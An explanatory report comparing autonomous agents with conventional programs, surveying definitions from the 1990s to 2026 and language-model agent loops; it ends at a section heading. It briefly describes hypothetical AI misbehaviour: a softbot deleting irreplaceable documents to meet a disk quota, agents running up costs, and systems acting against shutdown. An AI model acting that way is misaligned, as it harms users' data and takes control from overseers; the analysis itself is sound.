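# What distinguishes autonomous goal-directed agents from conventional computer programs

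## Programs, agents and the two questions

In computer science an agent is a system that people describe as acting on its environment in pursuit of a goal. An autonomous agent does so without step-by-step direction from a person or another program. Agents are usually contrasted with conventional programs, whose developers specify the response to each situation before the program runs. Since the 1990s researchers have proposed distinguishing agents by whether they sense and act, control the order of their own steps, contain some representation of a goal, or persist and adapt, but they have never agreed on one criterion. Software companies have begun to offer products called "agents", and writers on the risks of artificial intelligence use the same word for the kind of system they fear.

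### Programs and processes

A program does nothing by itself. *The Abstraction*, a chapter of the Arpaci-Dusseaus' operating systems textbook, describes it as a set of instructions stored on a disk, perhaps with some data. The operating system copies those bytes into memory and starts the processor at the program's entry point. The running program is called a process. A register in the processor, the program counter, holds the address of the next instruction.

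Control flow is the order in which a program's steps run, together with whatever decides that order. By default, the steps run from top to bottom. A branch chooses between two paths depending on whether a condition holds, and a loop repeats a group of steps. A subroutine is a named group of instructions that other parts of the program can call. When one does, execution jumps to the subroutine, runs it and returns to the point just after the call. A payroll program might loop over the staff list, call a subroutine to work out each person's tax, and branch if someone joined in the middle of the month.

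The developers of the payroll program fixed the rule that determines its steps, but they didn't fix every step in advance, because the steps vary from month to month with the staff list.

### Environments and policies

A system's environment is whatever supplies its inputs and is changed by its outputs. For the payroll program, that means staff records and, eventually, bank accounts. According to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (training by numerical reward), anything an agent cannot change at will belongs to its environment. A robot's own motors and sensors therefore usually fall outside the agent. The boundary between agent and environment can also depend on the purpose of the analysis.

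A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation or history a system may meet. If H is the set of possible input histories and A is the set of available actions, a policy is a function f: H → A. The chapter *Intelligent Agents* in Russell and Norvig's AI textbook gives the example of a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. Its sensors register which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. One simple policy is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square.

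Russell and Norvig distinguish this policy, which they call the agent function, from the agent program, the software that produces it. Many programs can produce the same policy. The vacuum cleaner could use a one-line rule or a table that lists an action for every history, and an observer could not tell which it was using. The table grows quickly as histories get longer. Two squares, each clean or dirty, make four possible inputs, so a table of all histories up to ten inputs long has about 1.4 million rows.

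### How a language model comes to act

A language model by itself maps text to text. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, calls such a model a stateless inference engine, meaning that it responds to each prompt and carries nothing over to the next request. Turning it into an agent requires a loop, tools and a form of memory. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how OpenAI's coding agent Codex supplies all three.

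An ordinary program, called the harness, first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a description of each available tool (one of them runs commands on the user's computer), some notes about the working folder, and the user's request. The harness sends this prompt to the model, which outputs either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the output is a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This loop repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model outputs a message for the user and control returns to them.

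The model retains nothing between requests. The harness sends the whole history again with every request, as Bolin describes, and replaces it with a shorter version when it grows past a set length. Memory across sessions is also text that a person or program stored earlier. *Memorix* (2026) distinguishes the ways this text reaches the model by timing and trigger. Some rule files enter the prompt before the loop starts, others take effect only when the agent opens files in a particular folder, and some systems search an external store for fragments similar to the current task.

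The system thus has three parts, which *AgentStepper* (2026) calls the agent program, the language model and the tools. None of them looks much like an agent on its own. A command to delete a folder is harmless as text on a screen, but it deletes the folder once a harness passes it to the operating system. The model may be identical in both cases. No developer wrote down, in the harness or anywhere else, which command comes next. The system works out its course of action at run time, which Foster calls policy generation, and much of the dispute about agents depends on this process.

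### Two questions

People who argue about agents are often trying to answer two questions at once. The first is which systems count as agents, and the second is which properties make a system dangerous.

The answers to the two questions can be very different. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) proposes a definition, one of many in circulation at the time, under which a thermostat is an agent and a payroll program is not. Its classification of software agents includes both computer viruses and Sumpy, a program that compresses and backs up files. This may be a perfectly good classification, but it gives little help to anyone who wants to know what to be afraid of.

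Foster's stricter definition of an agent excludes the Kubernetes operator, software that manages programs running on a group of servers, because its developers fixed its policy in advance. An operator with a bad rule could still take down every service on those servers. Russell and Norvig treat "agent" as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. They remark in *Intelligent Agents* that one could call a pocket calculator an agent, but that this would not help us understand calculators.

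The two questions may have the same answer, if the properties that lead people to call something an agent also make it riskier. Foster holds a view close to this. He traces runaway costs, hijacked behaviour and poor oversight in deployed agents to a common cause, which is that their behaviour arises at run time. But some of the properties associated with agents may only be a way of building software, and warnings about them would then concern only how a program is built. The only way to find out is to examine the criteria one at a time.

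### What counts as danger

Danger is a matter of degree. A contained accident is mild: a payroll program overpays forty people, someone notices, and the firm takes the money back the next month. A process that runs out of control on one machine is not much worse, because operating systems have long included an interface for killing it, which *The Abstraction* calls "quite useful".

Stopping the process does not always undo the harm. Foster describes a scenario in which an agent monitoring a cloud deployment detects an anomaly and responds by starting more and more paid resources. Nobody notices the cost until the budget is gone, and shutting down the agent won't recover the money. Stopping an agent can also be difficult. Franklin and Graesser observed that a human can usually shut down a software agent, "but not always", because one that moves around the internet may be impossible to recall.

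The far end of the scale is large harm that continues when people try to stop it. It might continue because people can't reach copies of the system, or because the system acts against attempts to shut it down. Arguments for catastrophic risk from AI are about this kind of harm, and a property that matters for it may not matter in a payroll office. Three quantities describe harm anywhere on the scale: how likely it is, how large it is, and how far people can reverse it.

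### The test

The test that follows is this report's own, but its first step borrows from refactoring, an old and common programming practice. Fowler (2004), in *Definition Of Refactoring*, defines refactoring as a change to internal structure that makes software easier to understand and cheaper to modify "without changing its observable behavior".

So the first step is to ask whether the program could be rewritten without the property and still behave the same way. For example, a payroll program that adds up wages from the top of the staff list could start from the bottom instead and print the same total. The direction of adding is a matter of engineering style, as is any property that can be added or removed without changing what the software does in any situation.

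If no such rewrite exists, the next step is to vary the property alone and ask whether the likelihood, size or reversibility of harm changes. Suppose one version of the payroll program sends payments straight to the bank and another prints a list for a clerk to approve. No rewrite that preserves behaviour can get rid of that difference. It also bears directly on how often a mistake reaches people's accounts, so direct access to the bank is danger-relevant. (Some properties show in behaviour and have no bearing on harm at all, like the colour of a login screen. They can be left aside.)

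A third verdict, "oversight-relevant", is needed because of the purpose Fowler includes in his definition. It applies to a property that matters only because it affects how well people can inspect and correct the system. For example, two payroll programs may print identical payslips although one has readable code and the other has tangled code. The difference has no effect while the payslips are correct. But when a tax rule in the code turns out to be wrong, someone has to find and fix it, and in the tangled program that may take weeks, during which more payslips will be wrong. A property that does show in behaviour is also oversight-relevant if it affects harm only through inspection and correction.

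If tables could be any size, almost any program could be rewritten as a list of histories and actions, and every inner property, including goals, would count as style under this test. The test therefore considers only rewrites that someone could actually carry out. This limit allows the table for a thermostat and excludes the one for a language-model agent, but some cases in between will be hard to judge.

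It is also hard to vary one property alone. Removing a language-model agent's memory will probably make it fail at long tasks too, which changes two properties at once. Much of the evidence for the second step therefore comes from comparing systems that differ in several ways. The surroundings also have to stay the same, because a thermostat fault that is a nuisance in a bedroom could spoil the stock in a vaccine store.

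Six systems serve as test cases. They range from software that almost nobody calls an agent to software whose makers sell it as one.

- A payroll program reads staff records, works out what each person is owed, writes out the result and stops.
- A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a setting and turns the heating on or off.
- A cluster controller, of which the Kubernetes operator is an example, runs in an endless loop that moves a group of servers towards a state someone has specified, and the documentation page Kubernetes' *Controllers* introduces the idea with a thermostat.
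- A game-playing network is a neural network that maps positions to moves, after training in which wins earned a reward and losses a penalty.
- A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine across a network, with nobody starting the individual copies.
- A language-model agent is a language model in a loop with tools and memory, at work on a task such as repairing faulty code.

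## Definitions of a software agent since the 1990s

All six of these systems count as agents under the broadest definition in common use. In the 1995 edition of their textbook, Russell and Norvig defined an agent as anything that "can be viewed as perceiving its environment" through sensors and acting on it through effectors. For software, the sensors and effectors are strings of bits going in and out, so the payroll program counts as perceiving staff records and acting on bank accounts. Even a clock qualifies, though Russell and Norvig call it a degenerate agent because its surroundings don't affect how its hands move.

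Franklin and Graesser pointed out that if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, every program is an agent. Separating agents from other programs therefore required a narrower definition, and different groups in the 1990s narrowed it in different ways.

### What each definition added

Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Lab, narrowed the definition by restricting the environment and adding goals. Her autonomous agents, in the definition that Franklin and Graesser quote, inhabit a "complex dynamic environment", sense and act in it autonomously, and thereby achieve the goals or tasks for which they were designed. A thermostat probably doesn't qualify, since its whole environment is one temperature. A payroll program is harder to exclude, because staff lists and tax rules change often and paying people correctly is a task it was designed to do.

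Smith, Cypher and Spohrer, at Apple, added persistence to the definition when they described KidSim, a system for programming agents without a programming language. They defined an agent as a persistent piece of software with a specific purpose. Persistence distinguished agents from subroutines, and the specific purpose distinguished them from large applications that do many things, such as word processors. Franklin and Graesser thought persistence was important but doubted the requirement of a specific purpose.

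An IBM white paper added the user to the definition of an agent. It described agents as software that carries out operations on behalf of a person or another program, with "some degree of independence or autonomy", using some knowledge of what the user wants. Franklin and Graesser asked whether "some degree of independence" would cover a payroll program, or one that started itself on a certain day of the month.

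IBM was using "agent" in a different ordinary sense, that of an estate agent who acts for a client. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) revives this sense for current business software with the term "agent-for", a system that serves a purpose that matters to somebody else. It also records the broadest sense, in which "anything that does anything is an agent". Franklin and Graesser based their definition on acting in general, because anyone who acts for someone else also acts.

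Some of the definitions hardly overlap. Jose Brustoloni required action in the real world, which excludes all software. The makers of SodaBot, an MIT tool for building agents, required dialogue and negotiation, which most of the other definitions leave out. Franklin and Graesser suspected that each definition came from the examples its author had in mind, and they admitted that theirs did too.

Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings tried to bring some order to this in a survey of 1995, *Intelligent Agents: Theory and Practice*. They distinguished a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. The weak notion has four properties:

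- autonomy, which means operating without direct intervention by people or others and having some control over one's own actions and internal state;
- social ability, which means interacting with other agents, and possibly people, through some kind of communication language;
- reactivity, which means perceiving the environment and responding in good time when it changes;
- pro-activeness, which means taking the initiative in pursuit of a goal and not only responding to events.

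They suggested a simple way to picture such an agent, as an ordinary running process with these four properties. The stronger notion, common among AI researchers, adds concepts usually applied to humans. Designers who use it describe or build the system in terms of knowledge, belief, intention and obligation, and a few have added emotion.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) write in *Active Inference* that only the weak notion of an agent survived, and that researchers mostly reduced it to autonomy and goal-directedness. They regard this as a loss and would recover part of the stronger notion by requiring that a system's actions follow from its beliefs and desires, and that an observer can trace the actions back to them.

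### Franklin and Graesser's definition, clause by clause

Franklin and Graesser wanted the broadest class of agents that would still exclude ordinary programs. Their definition of an autonomous agent has five clauses.

- The system is "situated within and a part of an environment". It is an agent only with respect to that environment, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras stops being an agent in the dark.
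- It "senses that environment and acts on it". Nobody else has to feed it input or make use of its output.
- It does this "over time". Franklin and Graesser explain the requirement elsewhere in the paper as being a continuously running process.
- It acts "in pursuit of its own agenda", which may come from evolution or from a designer.
- Its actions affect what it will sense later.

The phrase "its own" in the agenda clause does not mean that the system chose its agenda. Franklin (1997), in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, traces every agenda back to built-in sources of motivation, which he calls drives. A thermostat has one drive, to keep the temperature within a range, and its maker wired that drive into the mechanism. Franklin acknowledges that "drive" here describes a straightforward causal mechanism.

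The word "acts" causes more difficulty. Franklin says that a carpenter acts and a hammer does not. Similarly, the user acts when a payroll program produces pay cheques, but a thermostat acts by itself. Franklin also holds that only autonomous agents produce actions, which makes the definition circular, since being an agent depends on acting and acting depends on being an agent. The clause about acting therefore cannot distinguish the payroll program from the thermostat without the other clauses.

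Franklin and Graesser granted that one could describe a payroll program as sensing through its input and acting through its output. They still did not count it as an agent, because its output would not normally affect what it senses later and because it "runs once and then goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. They thought that one or both of these reasons would exclude most ordinary programs.

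Two spell checkers could do the same task with the same word list, yet only one of them may count as an agent. A spell checker that runs when the writer asks for it is not an agent, for the same reasons that the payroll program is not. One that corrects mistakes as the writer types "might well be an agent", because it runs continuously and its corrections become part of the text it reads next.

A thermostat and a bacterium both meet every clause of Franklin and Graesser's definition. Franklin and Graesser accepted this, remarking that strange things happen at the extremes and that anyone who adopts a definition runs such risks. They conceded that the class was probably too large to be useful until someone added further requirements, such as mobility or learning. Other accounts of goal pursuit judge the thermostat differently.

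They also drew up a family tree of agents, modelled on biological classification. It divides agents into biological, robotic and computational ones, and computational agents into software agents and artificial life. The software agents include programs for particular tasks, programs for entertainment, and computer viruses. They don't argue for the viruses separately, but a virus meets the clauses of the definition. It looks for files to infect, copies itself into them, and later encounters files it has changed. A computer worm would qualify in the same way. The definition does not distinguish these harmful programs from useful ones such as Sumpy, which compresses files.

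### A payroll program that meets its own effects

Whether the first reason for excluding the payroll program holds depends on what the program reads. Suppose a program runs once a month, reads the balance of the firm's bank account, and pays wages, plus bonuses if the balance is above £60,000. In March it reads a balance of £100,000 and pays out £45,000, including bonuses. No money comes in before the April run, so it then reads £55,000 and pays no bonuses. The March run has changed both what the April run senses and what it does.

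Franklin and Graesser could reply that an agent must act "so as to" affect its later sensing, and that these words express a purpose. A thermostat heats the room to change the temperature it measures, while the payroll program lowers the balance only as a side effect. But Franklin and Graesser explain the clause causally, saying that an agent's actions affect its later sensing by affecting its environment. The payroll program could also easily meet a requirement of purpose. If the developers add a rule that postpones bonuses to keep £20,000 in reserve, the program acts partly to control the balance it will read next month.

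The other clauses do little to exclude the payroll program. It reads the balance and sends the payments without help, and its goal of paying wages on the 28th is no more hardwired than the thermostat's goal of keeping a room warm. Only "over time" still excludes it, because it runs for a few minutes a month and then stops.

A programmer could remove that obstacle in an afternoon. At present the operating system starts the program on the 28th. She could instead keep one process running that sleeps until the 28th, does the payroll and goes back to sleep. Franklin and Graesser can hardly object to the sleeping, since Sumpy has a component that puts it to sleep when the computer is busy. As long as the machine stays on, the staff receive the same payments on the same day from either version. This payroll program therefore becomes an agent, or stops being one, through a change that is purely engineering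 style. (Continuity of memory or of a goal is a different matter from continuity of a process.)

Franklin and Graesser expected their definition to fail "around the edges", and one odd case doesn't make it useless for classification. But this odd case is the example they chose to show that agents and programs differ.

### The transistor

Wooldridge and Jennings, in *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, had already raised a similar objection to a looser definition, that an agent is anything that acts autonomously and rationally. Autonomy meant roughly what it means in the weak notion, and rationality meant maximising performance according to some "valuation function", a rule that scores outcomes. They argued that a transistor, a simple electronic switch, would then be an agent.

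The objection works because nobody directs a transistor while it operates, and one can always write a valuation function that it maximises. For example, the function could give the highest score whenever the transistor passes current in response to a signal or blocks current without one. One can write such a function for any device that behaves regularly, so rationality in this sense excludes none of them unless someone fixes the function before looking at the device.

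The AI researcher Yoav Shoham observed that people often reserve "agent" for high-level systems, which use symbolic representations and perhaps reason explicitly. Restricting the term this way would exclude transistors and thermostats, but Wooldridge and Jennings rejected the restriction because it would also exclude Rodney Brooks's robots, which did impressive things without such reasoning.

Wooldridge and Jennings were also dissatisfied with action as a basis for defining agents. In 1914 Gavrilo Princip pulled a trigger, fired a gun, killed Archduke Ferdinand and, on some accounts, started the First World War. All of these seem to be valid descriptions of one event. A definition based on what a system does has to specify which description counts, and they saw no good way to do so. They settled on the view that an agent is a system people can most conveniently describe in terms of beliefs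 and desires, which makes agency depend partly on who is describing it.

### What the definitions were for

Most of these researchers wanted to classify research, designs and products. Franklin and Graesser hoped for names that researchers could use without ambiguity. Russell and Norvig used the notion of an agent in design, listing a system's percepts, actions, goals and environment before building it. Their refinery controller, for example, reads temperatures and pressures and opens and closes valves, and its goals are purity, yield and safety.

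*Intelligent Agents: Theory and Practice* also cites a forecast by the consultancy Ovum that agent technology would be worth about $3.5 billion worldwide by 2000. Wooldridge and Jennings worried that people would apply "agent" to anything, making it a "noise" term. Their survey touches on harm mainly through benevolence, one of the further attributes that researchers discussed, which is the assumption that agents have no conflicting goals and always try to do what someone asks.

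Weld and Etzioni (1994) argued in *The First Law of Robotics*, which they described as a "call to arms", that people needed a credible way to make autonomous agents safe before releasing them. In one of their examples, someone tells a softbot (a software robot) to bring disk use below 90%. It succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents that the order did not mention and nobody had backed up.

The softbot Weld and Etzioni envisioned contains a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present state of the world to a goal. They gave the planner two kinds of standing constraint. The stricter kind, dont-disturb, forbids the planner from making a condition false if it was true at the start. Let W₀ be the initial state and Wⱼ the state after the j-th of n actions. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every object that C could refer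 to, C holds in Wⱼ whenever it held in W₀. For the softbot, C might be the condition that a file is on a backup tape or still exists on the disk.

Before the planner adds an action, it checks each of the action's effects against each constraint. Deleting a paper that is on disk but not on tape would make C false, so the planner can either archive the paper or keep it and search for space elsewhere. If no safe plan exists, it rejects the order.

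The milder constraint, restore, requires the softbot to tidy up by the end, for instance by recompressing any file it had to uncompress. Dont-disturb takes priority over the user's order, which takes priority over restore. The softbot doesn't have to repair anything that was already wrong when the order arrived, so it can satisfy every dont-disturb constraint by doing nothing. The dont-disturb constraints therefore can't contradict one another.

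Weld and Etzioni did not claim that this was the right way to formalise harm, and it relies on strong assumptions. The planner must have complete and correct information, nothing else can change the world while the planner works, and every action must have a predictable effect. Somebody also has to think of each constraint. If the constraints cover documents but not photographs, the planner may delete the photographs.

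In their example, the softbot that deletes the documents and the softbot that archives them first can both meet all five clauses of Franklin and Graesser's definition, so the definition does not distinguish the safe softbot from the unsafe one. A ten-line clean-up script that deletes the oldest files whenever the disk fills up could lose the same documents without any planning, and few people would call it an agent.

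### Five dimensions in 2026

The definition of "agent" is no more settled now than it was in the 1990s. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) collects definitions from several decades and reports "stark differences" between them. Some product descriptions define an agent as something that uses artificial intelligence, which doesn't make clear whether a system that only answers prompts would qualify.

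Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, argues that such vagueness makes research hard to evaluate and will eventually cause trouble for policy. Bent's remedy is to replace the question of whether a system is an agent with a scale of "agenticness". Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, build a survey on this scale, which has five dimensions:

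- environmental interaction, or how a system perceives, understands and changes its surroundings;
- learning and adaptation, or how it improves its performance and modifies its behaviour;
- autonomy, or how far it operates without outside guidance;
- goal-directed behaviour, or how it forms, understands and achieves objectives;
- temporal coherence, or how well it stays logically consistent across memory, context and intent.

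Lassiter and Bent find that there is still no widely accepted definition of an agent. They quote a 2026 textbook in which agents perceive, decide autonomously and optimise networks, and a research article from the same year in which agents complete specific tasks and communicate with other agents. AI companies don't agree on a definition either. This complicates testing, because people may call a system an agent if it uses tools, pursues an objective over many steps, or adapts over time, and each of these abilities needs a different test.

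Most of the five dimensions would have been familiar in 1996. Learning, which Franklin and Graesser treated as optional, is now a core characteristic, while Wooldridge and Jennings's social ability no longer is. The larger change is that agenticness is now a matter of degree, so a thermostat can score low instead of posing a problem for the definition. But Bent defines agenticness as the degree to which a system has the characteristics "commonly associated with an agent", so the scale still depends on the term it was supposed to replace.

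In their discussion of autonomy, Lassiter and Bent write that harmful behaviour becomes more likely as agents gain autonomy, and they list several safety metrics from other researchers. One of these, risk, is the probability that a system breaks a rule multiplied by the average severity when it does. Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. A system that breaks a rule in 5 tasks out of 100, with an average severity of 0.5, has a risk of 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025.

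The formula covers the likelihood and size of harm but has no separate term for reversibility. A recoverable overpayment and the loss of the only copy of a document could receive the same score if the person choosing the severity levels didn't consider recovery. The formula also doesn't depend on whether the system is an agent, so one could calculate it for a payroll program.

### Sensing and acting under the test

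Sensing and acting are essential to these systems, not a matter of engineering style. A thermostat can't control the temperature without input and output, and the other five systems also need both to function.

All six systems sense and act by Russell and Norvig's definition, and so does almost every program that people run. That criterion alone can't explain why people fear a worm more than a payroll program, and it doesn't separate systems by how dangerous they are.

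Systems differ in what they can act on, and this affects how dangerous they are, as with the payroll program that has direct access to the bank. Similarly, in a hospital, a spell checker that replaces an unfamiliar drug name is riskier than one that only underlines it. Permissions also matter, because a softbot that cannot delete documents will not lose them by deletion, whatever plan it finds. What a system can sense matters too, since a softbot that can't tell which files are on tape can't reliably avoid deleting the ones that aren't.

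When a system's actions affect its own later input, this can also change how much harm it does. A heating timer with the wrong setting runs for the same wrong hours every day. A thermostat with crossed wires turns the heating on when the room is warm, which makes the room warmer and keeps the heating on. In a working thermostat, the same feedback corrects errors, so feedback can reduce harm as well as increase it.

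How much damage a program can do does not depend on whether it is an agent or a conventional program. A payroll program with access to the firm's bank account can do more damage than a game-playing network whose moves change only the position on a board.

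## Who decides the next step

Agents and conventional programs can both sense and act. In his chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Michael Wooldridge distinguishes them mainly by whether the system itself decides what to do next. He considers a conventional program acceptable for payroll processing, but wants agents for tasks in which the system must decide for itself how to meet its design objectives. "Decide for itself" could describe several arrangements, some of them much older than language models.

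### From subroutines to agents

A subroutine does not control when other parts of the program call it. In an event-driven program, the developer decides what the steps are but not the order in which they run. The program waits for an outside event, such as a mouse click, and then runs the code the developer wrote for that event.

*Go to the Ant* (Parunak, 1996) describes the history of programming as a movement of control into smaller units of software. Parunak considers the source of each unit's code, the data it works on, and the decision to run it.

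| | Single undivided program | Structured programming | Objects | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | outside the unit | inside | inside | inside |
| Data | outside | outside | inside | inside |
| When it runs | outside | outside (a call) | outside (a message) | inside (rules and goals) |

In this scheme, an agent is an object with goals and its own thread of control, a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others. Parunak calls it an "active object with initiative".

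The difference in the last row of the table can be just a matter of engineering style. Wooldridge mentions xbiff, a small utility that watches a user's incoming email and changes an icon when there are unread messages. It checks continually, so a rule inside it determines when the icon changes. A programmer could instead have the mail system call xbiff whenever a message arrives. The decision to run would then come from outside xbiff, but the user would see the same icon change at practically the same moment.

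### Objects that refuse

An object combines data with methods, the operations that other parts of a program may perform on that data. A bank account object might hold a balance and offer a method for withdrawing money. Other code can't change the balance directly, but it can call the withdrawal method at any time. Wooldridge concludes that an object controls its own state but not its own behaviour.

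As he describes them, agents send each other requests, and the agent that receives a request decides whether to carry it out. He repeats the slogan "Objects do it for free; agents do it for money." ADTmag's *Objects and Agents* (2001) describes agents as objects that can say "No" as well as "Go". Objects and agents differ in this way because a developer who writes all the objects in a system can assume that they serve a common goal, but agents that different companies have built may not share one.

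Wooldridge admits that a programmer could write the decision into the method itself. The withdrawal method could check the balance first and refuse to go below zero. He answers that this kind of autonomy is not part of the basic object-oriented model. That may be a good reason to teach the two models separately, but he still concedes that either can produce the same refusals. What a system refuses affects the harm it can do. Refusing an overdraft prevents a loss, while refusing a request to stop might cause one, regardless of whether the programmer thinks of the code as an object or an agent.

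### One refund request, handled twice

In systems built on language models, the distinction depends on whether the developer's code or the model's output determines the order of steps. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls both designs "agentic systems", but distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools run through "predefined code paths", from agents, in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Willison (2024), in a blog entry of the same title recommending Anthropic's post, praises it for defining "agent" at all, since most people who use the word seem to assume that everyone shares their definition.

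OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". That definition alone might cover a payroll program, but the guide excludes applications, such as simple chatbots, that contain a language model without using it to control how the task proceeds. In an agent, the model selects tools as the situation changes, recognises when the task is complete, and can stop and hand control back to the user. (OpenAI uses "workflow" for any sequence of steps towards a user's goal, whoever chooses them. The word has Anthropic's narrower meaning here.) The two companies' short definitions differ, as Lassiter and Bent point out, but in their longer explanations both companies say that the model must control the order of steps.

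The two companies even use the same task as an example. Anthropic mentions refund requests as something a workflow can sort and send to the right process, and OpenAI lists refund approval among the decisions that suit an agent. A simple workflow for refunds might look like this:

```
order = find_order(message)

if order.days_since_delivery > 30:
    amount = order.price / 2
else:
    amount = order.price

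if ask_model("Does the customer report damage?", message) == "yes":
    log_damage(order)
else:
    send_return_label(order)

if amount > 100:
    send_to_clerk(order, amount)
else:
    pay(order, amount)
```

An agent for the same job might look like this:

```
history = [instructions, tool_descriptions, message]

repeat up to 20 times:
    step = ask_model(history)
    if step is a reply to the customer:
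        send(step)
        stop
    result = run(step.tool, step.arguments)
    add step and result to history

send_to_clerk(history)
```

In the workflow, the model answers one question, and the developer's code determines what happens after either answer. The agent's loop is also ordinary code, and shorter, but no line in it contains the thirty-day rule or requires finding the order before paying. The developer may include both requirements in the instructions, but the model's output determines whether they are followed. The developer does set the limit of twenty rounds, and both companies describe such limits as common practice.

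Some designs fall between the two. In one that Anthropic classes as a workflow, a central model splits a task into parts and passes them to other models. The developer fixes the sequence of splitting, delegating and combining, but the model decides what the parts are because they depend on the task. In coding, for example, the number of files that need changing varies from task to task. Control of the next step is therefore a matter of degree, even in Anthropic's scheme.

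### Counting the paths

The refund workflow contains three yes-or-no branches, one after another. Each branch doubles the number of paths through the code, so there are eight in total, and a tester could try them all in a morning.

An agent with ten tools that makes twenty calls could make them in 10²⁰ different sequences. A computer checking a million sequences a second would need about three million years to check them all. The true number of possibilities is larger, because each call also has arguments, such as the amount to pay. However, the model would never produce most of these sequences, because they contain steps that a refund rarely requires, such as looking up the same order twenty times.

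A conventional payroll program that loops over 300 employees and branches once for each has 2³⁰⁰ possible paths, or about 10⁹⁰. Scheiner and Morris (2023), in *Go to the Ant*, a set of slides on Parunak's paper, present a similarly large number as an advantage of agents. A programmer who builds a hundred agents with ten behaviours each writes only 1,000 behaviours, but the agents can combine them in about 10¹⁰⁰ ways.

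A large number of paths is a problem for testers only when they have no shorter description to check instead. Nobody needs to test 10⁹⁰ payroll runs, because the program applies the same rule to each employee, whatever it did for the previous one, and two test cases cover both sides of the branch. With the refund agent, each step may depend on everything in the history, and there is no short rule that a person could read to find out how.

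### Executing and generating a policy

Foster bases his account of agents on the difference between executing a policy and generating one. The Kubernetes operator executes a policy. If a user has asked for five copies of a web server and one crashes, the operator detects that only four are running and starts another, following steps its developer wrote in advance. An agent can instead take a goal stated in ordinary language and produce a course of action that did not exist beforehand.

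Foster treats this as a continuum with four stages: fixed procedure, parameterised policy, planner or synthesiser, and open-ended policy generator. Each successive stage leaves more of the behaviour to be decided at run time rather than at design time. In a refund system, a fixed procedure might repay every customer in full within thirty days. A parameterised policy would let a manager change the thirty-day limit. A planner would search a list of possible actions and their effects for a combination that resolved the complaint at an acceptable cost. The agent loop above belongs to the last stage, the open-ended policy generator.

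Payroll programs are generally at or near the first stage, and thermostats and Kubernetes operators are at the second. The game-playing network is harder to place because training, rather than a developer, produced its policy, but the policy was complete before the first game. Foster acknowledges that learning systems complicate his distinction.

His working definition of an agent has four parts, which he writes as (G, Π, M, E).

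- G is a specification of the goal, which may be incomplete and may change.
- Π is a policy generator, which determines courses of action from the goal, observations, memory and available capabilities.
- M is memory that persists across interactions and influences later behaviour.
- E is an interface to the environment, made up of the actions the agent can take and the observations it can receive.

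The refund agent's goal is to settle the complaint, its generator is the model in its loop, and its interface is the ten tools and their results. It is less clear whether the agent has memory. If the harness discards the history after each customer, the answer depends on whether each tool call counts as an interaction. Foster intends the four parts as a conceptual guide and leaves a formal model to later work.

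The operator has an interface and something like a goal, the state the user asked for. Whether storing a goal as data amounts to having one is a separate dispute. In Foster's view, the operator lacks Π.

NASA's Remote Agent is a harder case for Foster. He first groups autonomous spacecraft with the operator, as systems that follow plans with contingencies written in advance. But he then grants that Remote Agent synthesised plans on board 25 years ago, in response to its goals and to changing conditions on the spacecraft. Remote Agent also seems to satisfy the definition in OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents*, which requires a system to plan, decide and act independently towards a goal within limits that people have set.

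Foster answers that Remote Agent planned within a model its engineers had written. Classical planners of this kind need a formal description of the possible states, a list of actions and their effects, and a representation of the goal. The hard part is searching through the combinations. Weld and Etzioni's softbot planned the same way. A language-model agent often has no such list of actions and effects. While it acts, it has to work out what a tool will do, which observations matter and whether an action is reversible. Foster therefore reserves Π for generators that need no complete model of the task in advance, which leaves Remote Agent at the third stage of his continuum.

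### The table again

A foundation model (a large network trained on broad data) does not change while people use it. Foster himself notes that it is "a fixed parameterized function" when it runs. Given the same history and the same random numbers, it produces the same next step. One could therefore say that the agent's whole policy existed when training ended, and that the agent executes it just as the operator executes its own.

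The formal model in Wooldridge's *Intelligent Agents* supports this objection. It treats an agent as only a policy, and it counts two agents as behaviourally equivalent if they have the same possible histories in every environment. A table with one row for each history could therefore be equivalent to a language-model agent, even though nobody would say that a table generates anything.

Nobody could build that table, though. If a model takes 1,000 tokens (fragments of words) as input and there are 50,000 possible tokens, the number of different inputs is 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 1 followed by 4,699 zeros. The test therefore excludes this rewrite. But this doesn't answer the objection, because the network's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) already encode the same function in a file of manageable size.

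Foster accepts that the function is fixed. He replies that his distinction rests on whether the designers had to list the behaviours or supply a model of how each action changes the world, not simply on whether the behaviour is new. This separates the refund agent from the refund workflow, whose developer had to write out every case.

He also argues that people can inspect and analyse a fixed policy before deployment, because the mapping from situation to response already exists. When a system generates its policy at run time, they can examine only the generator. The objection does weaken this part of his case, because a language-model agent's mapping also exists in advance, in its weights, but not in a form that a person can read.

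Developers also can't fully examine the game-playing network's behaviour in advance, even though its policy is complete before it plays. They can test it on many positions, but they can't read the weights to learn what it will do in the rest. Remote Agent's plans did not exist beforehand, but its engineers could read the model that the plans came from. Whether a system executes a policy or generates one therefore doesn't determine whether people can examine its behaviour in advance.

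### Whether the loop or the lack of checking is dangerous

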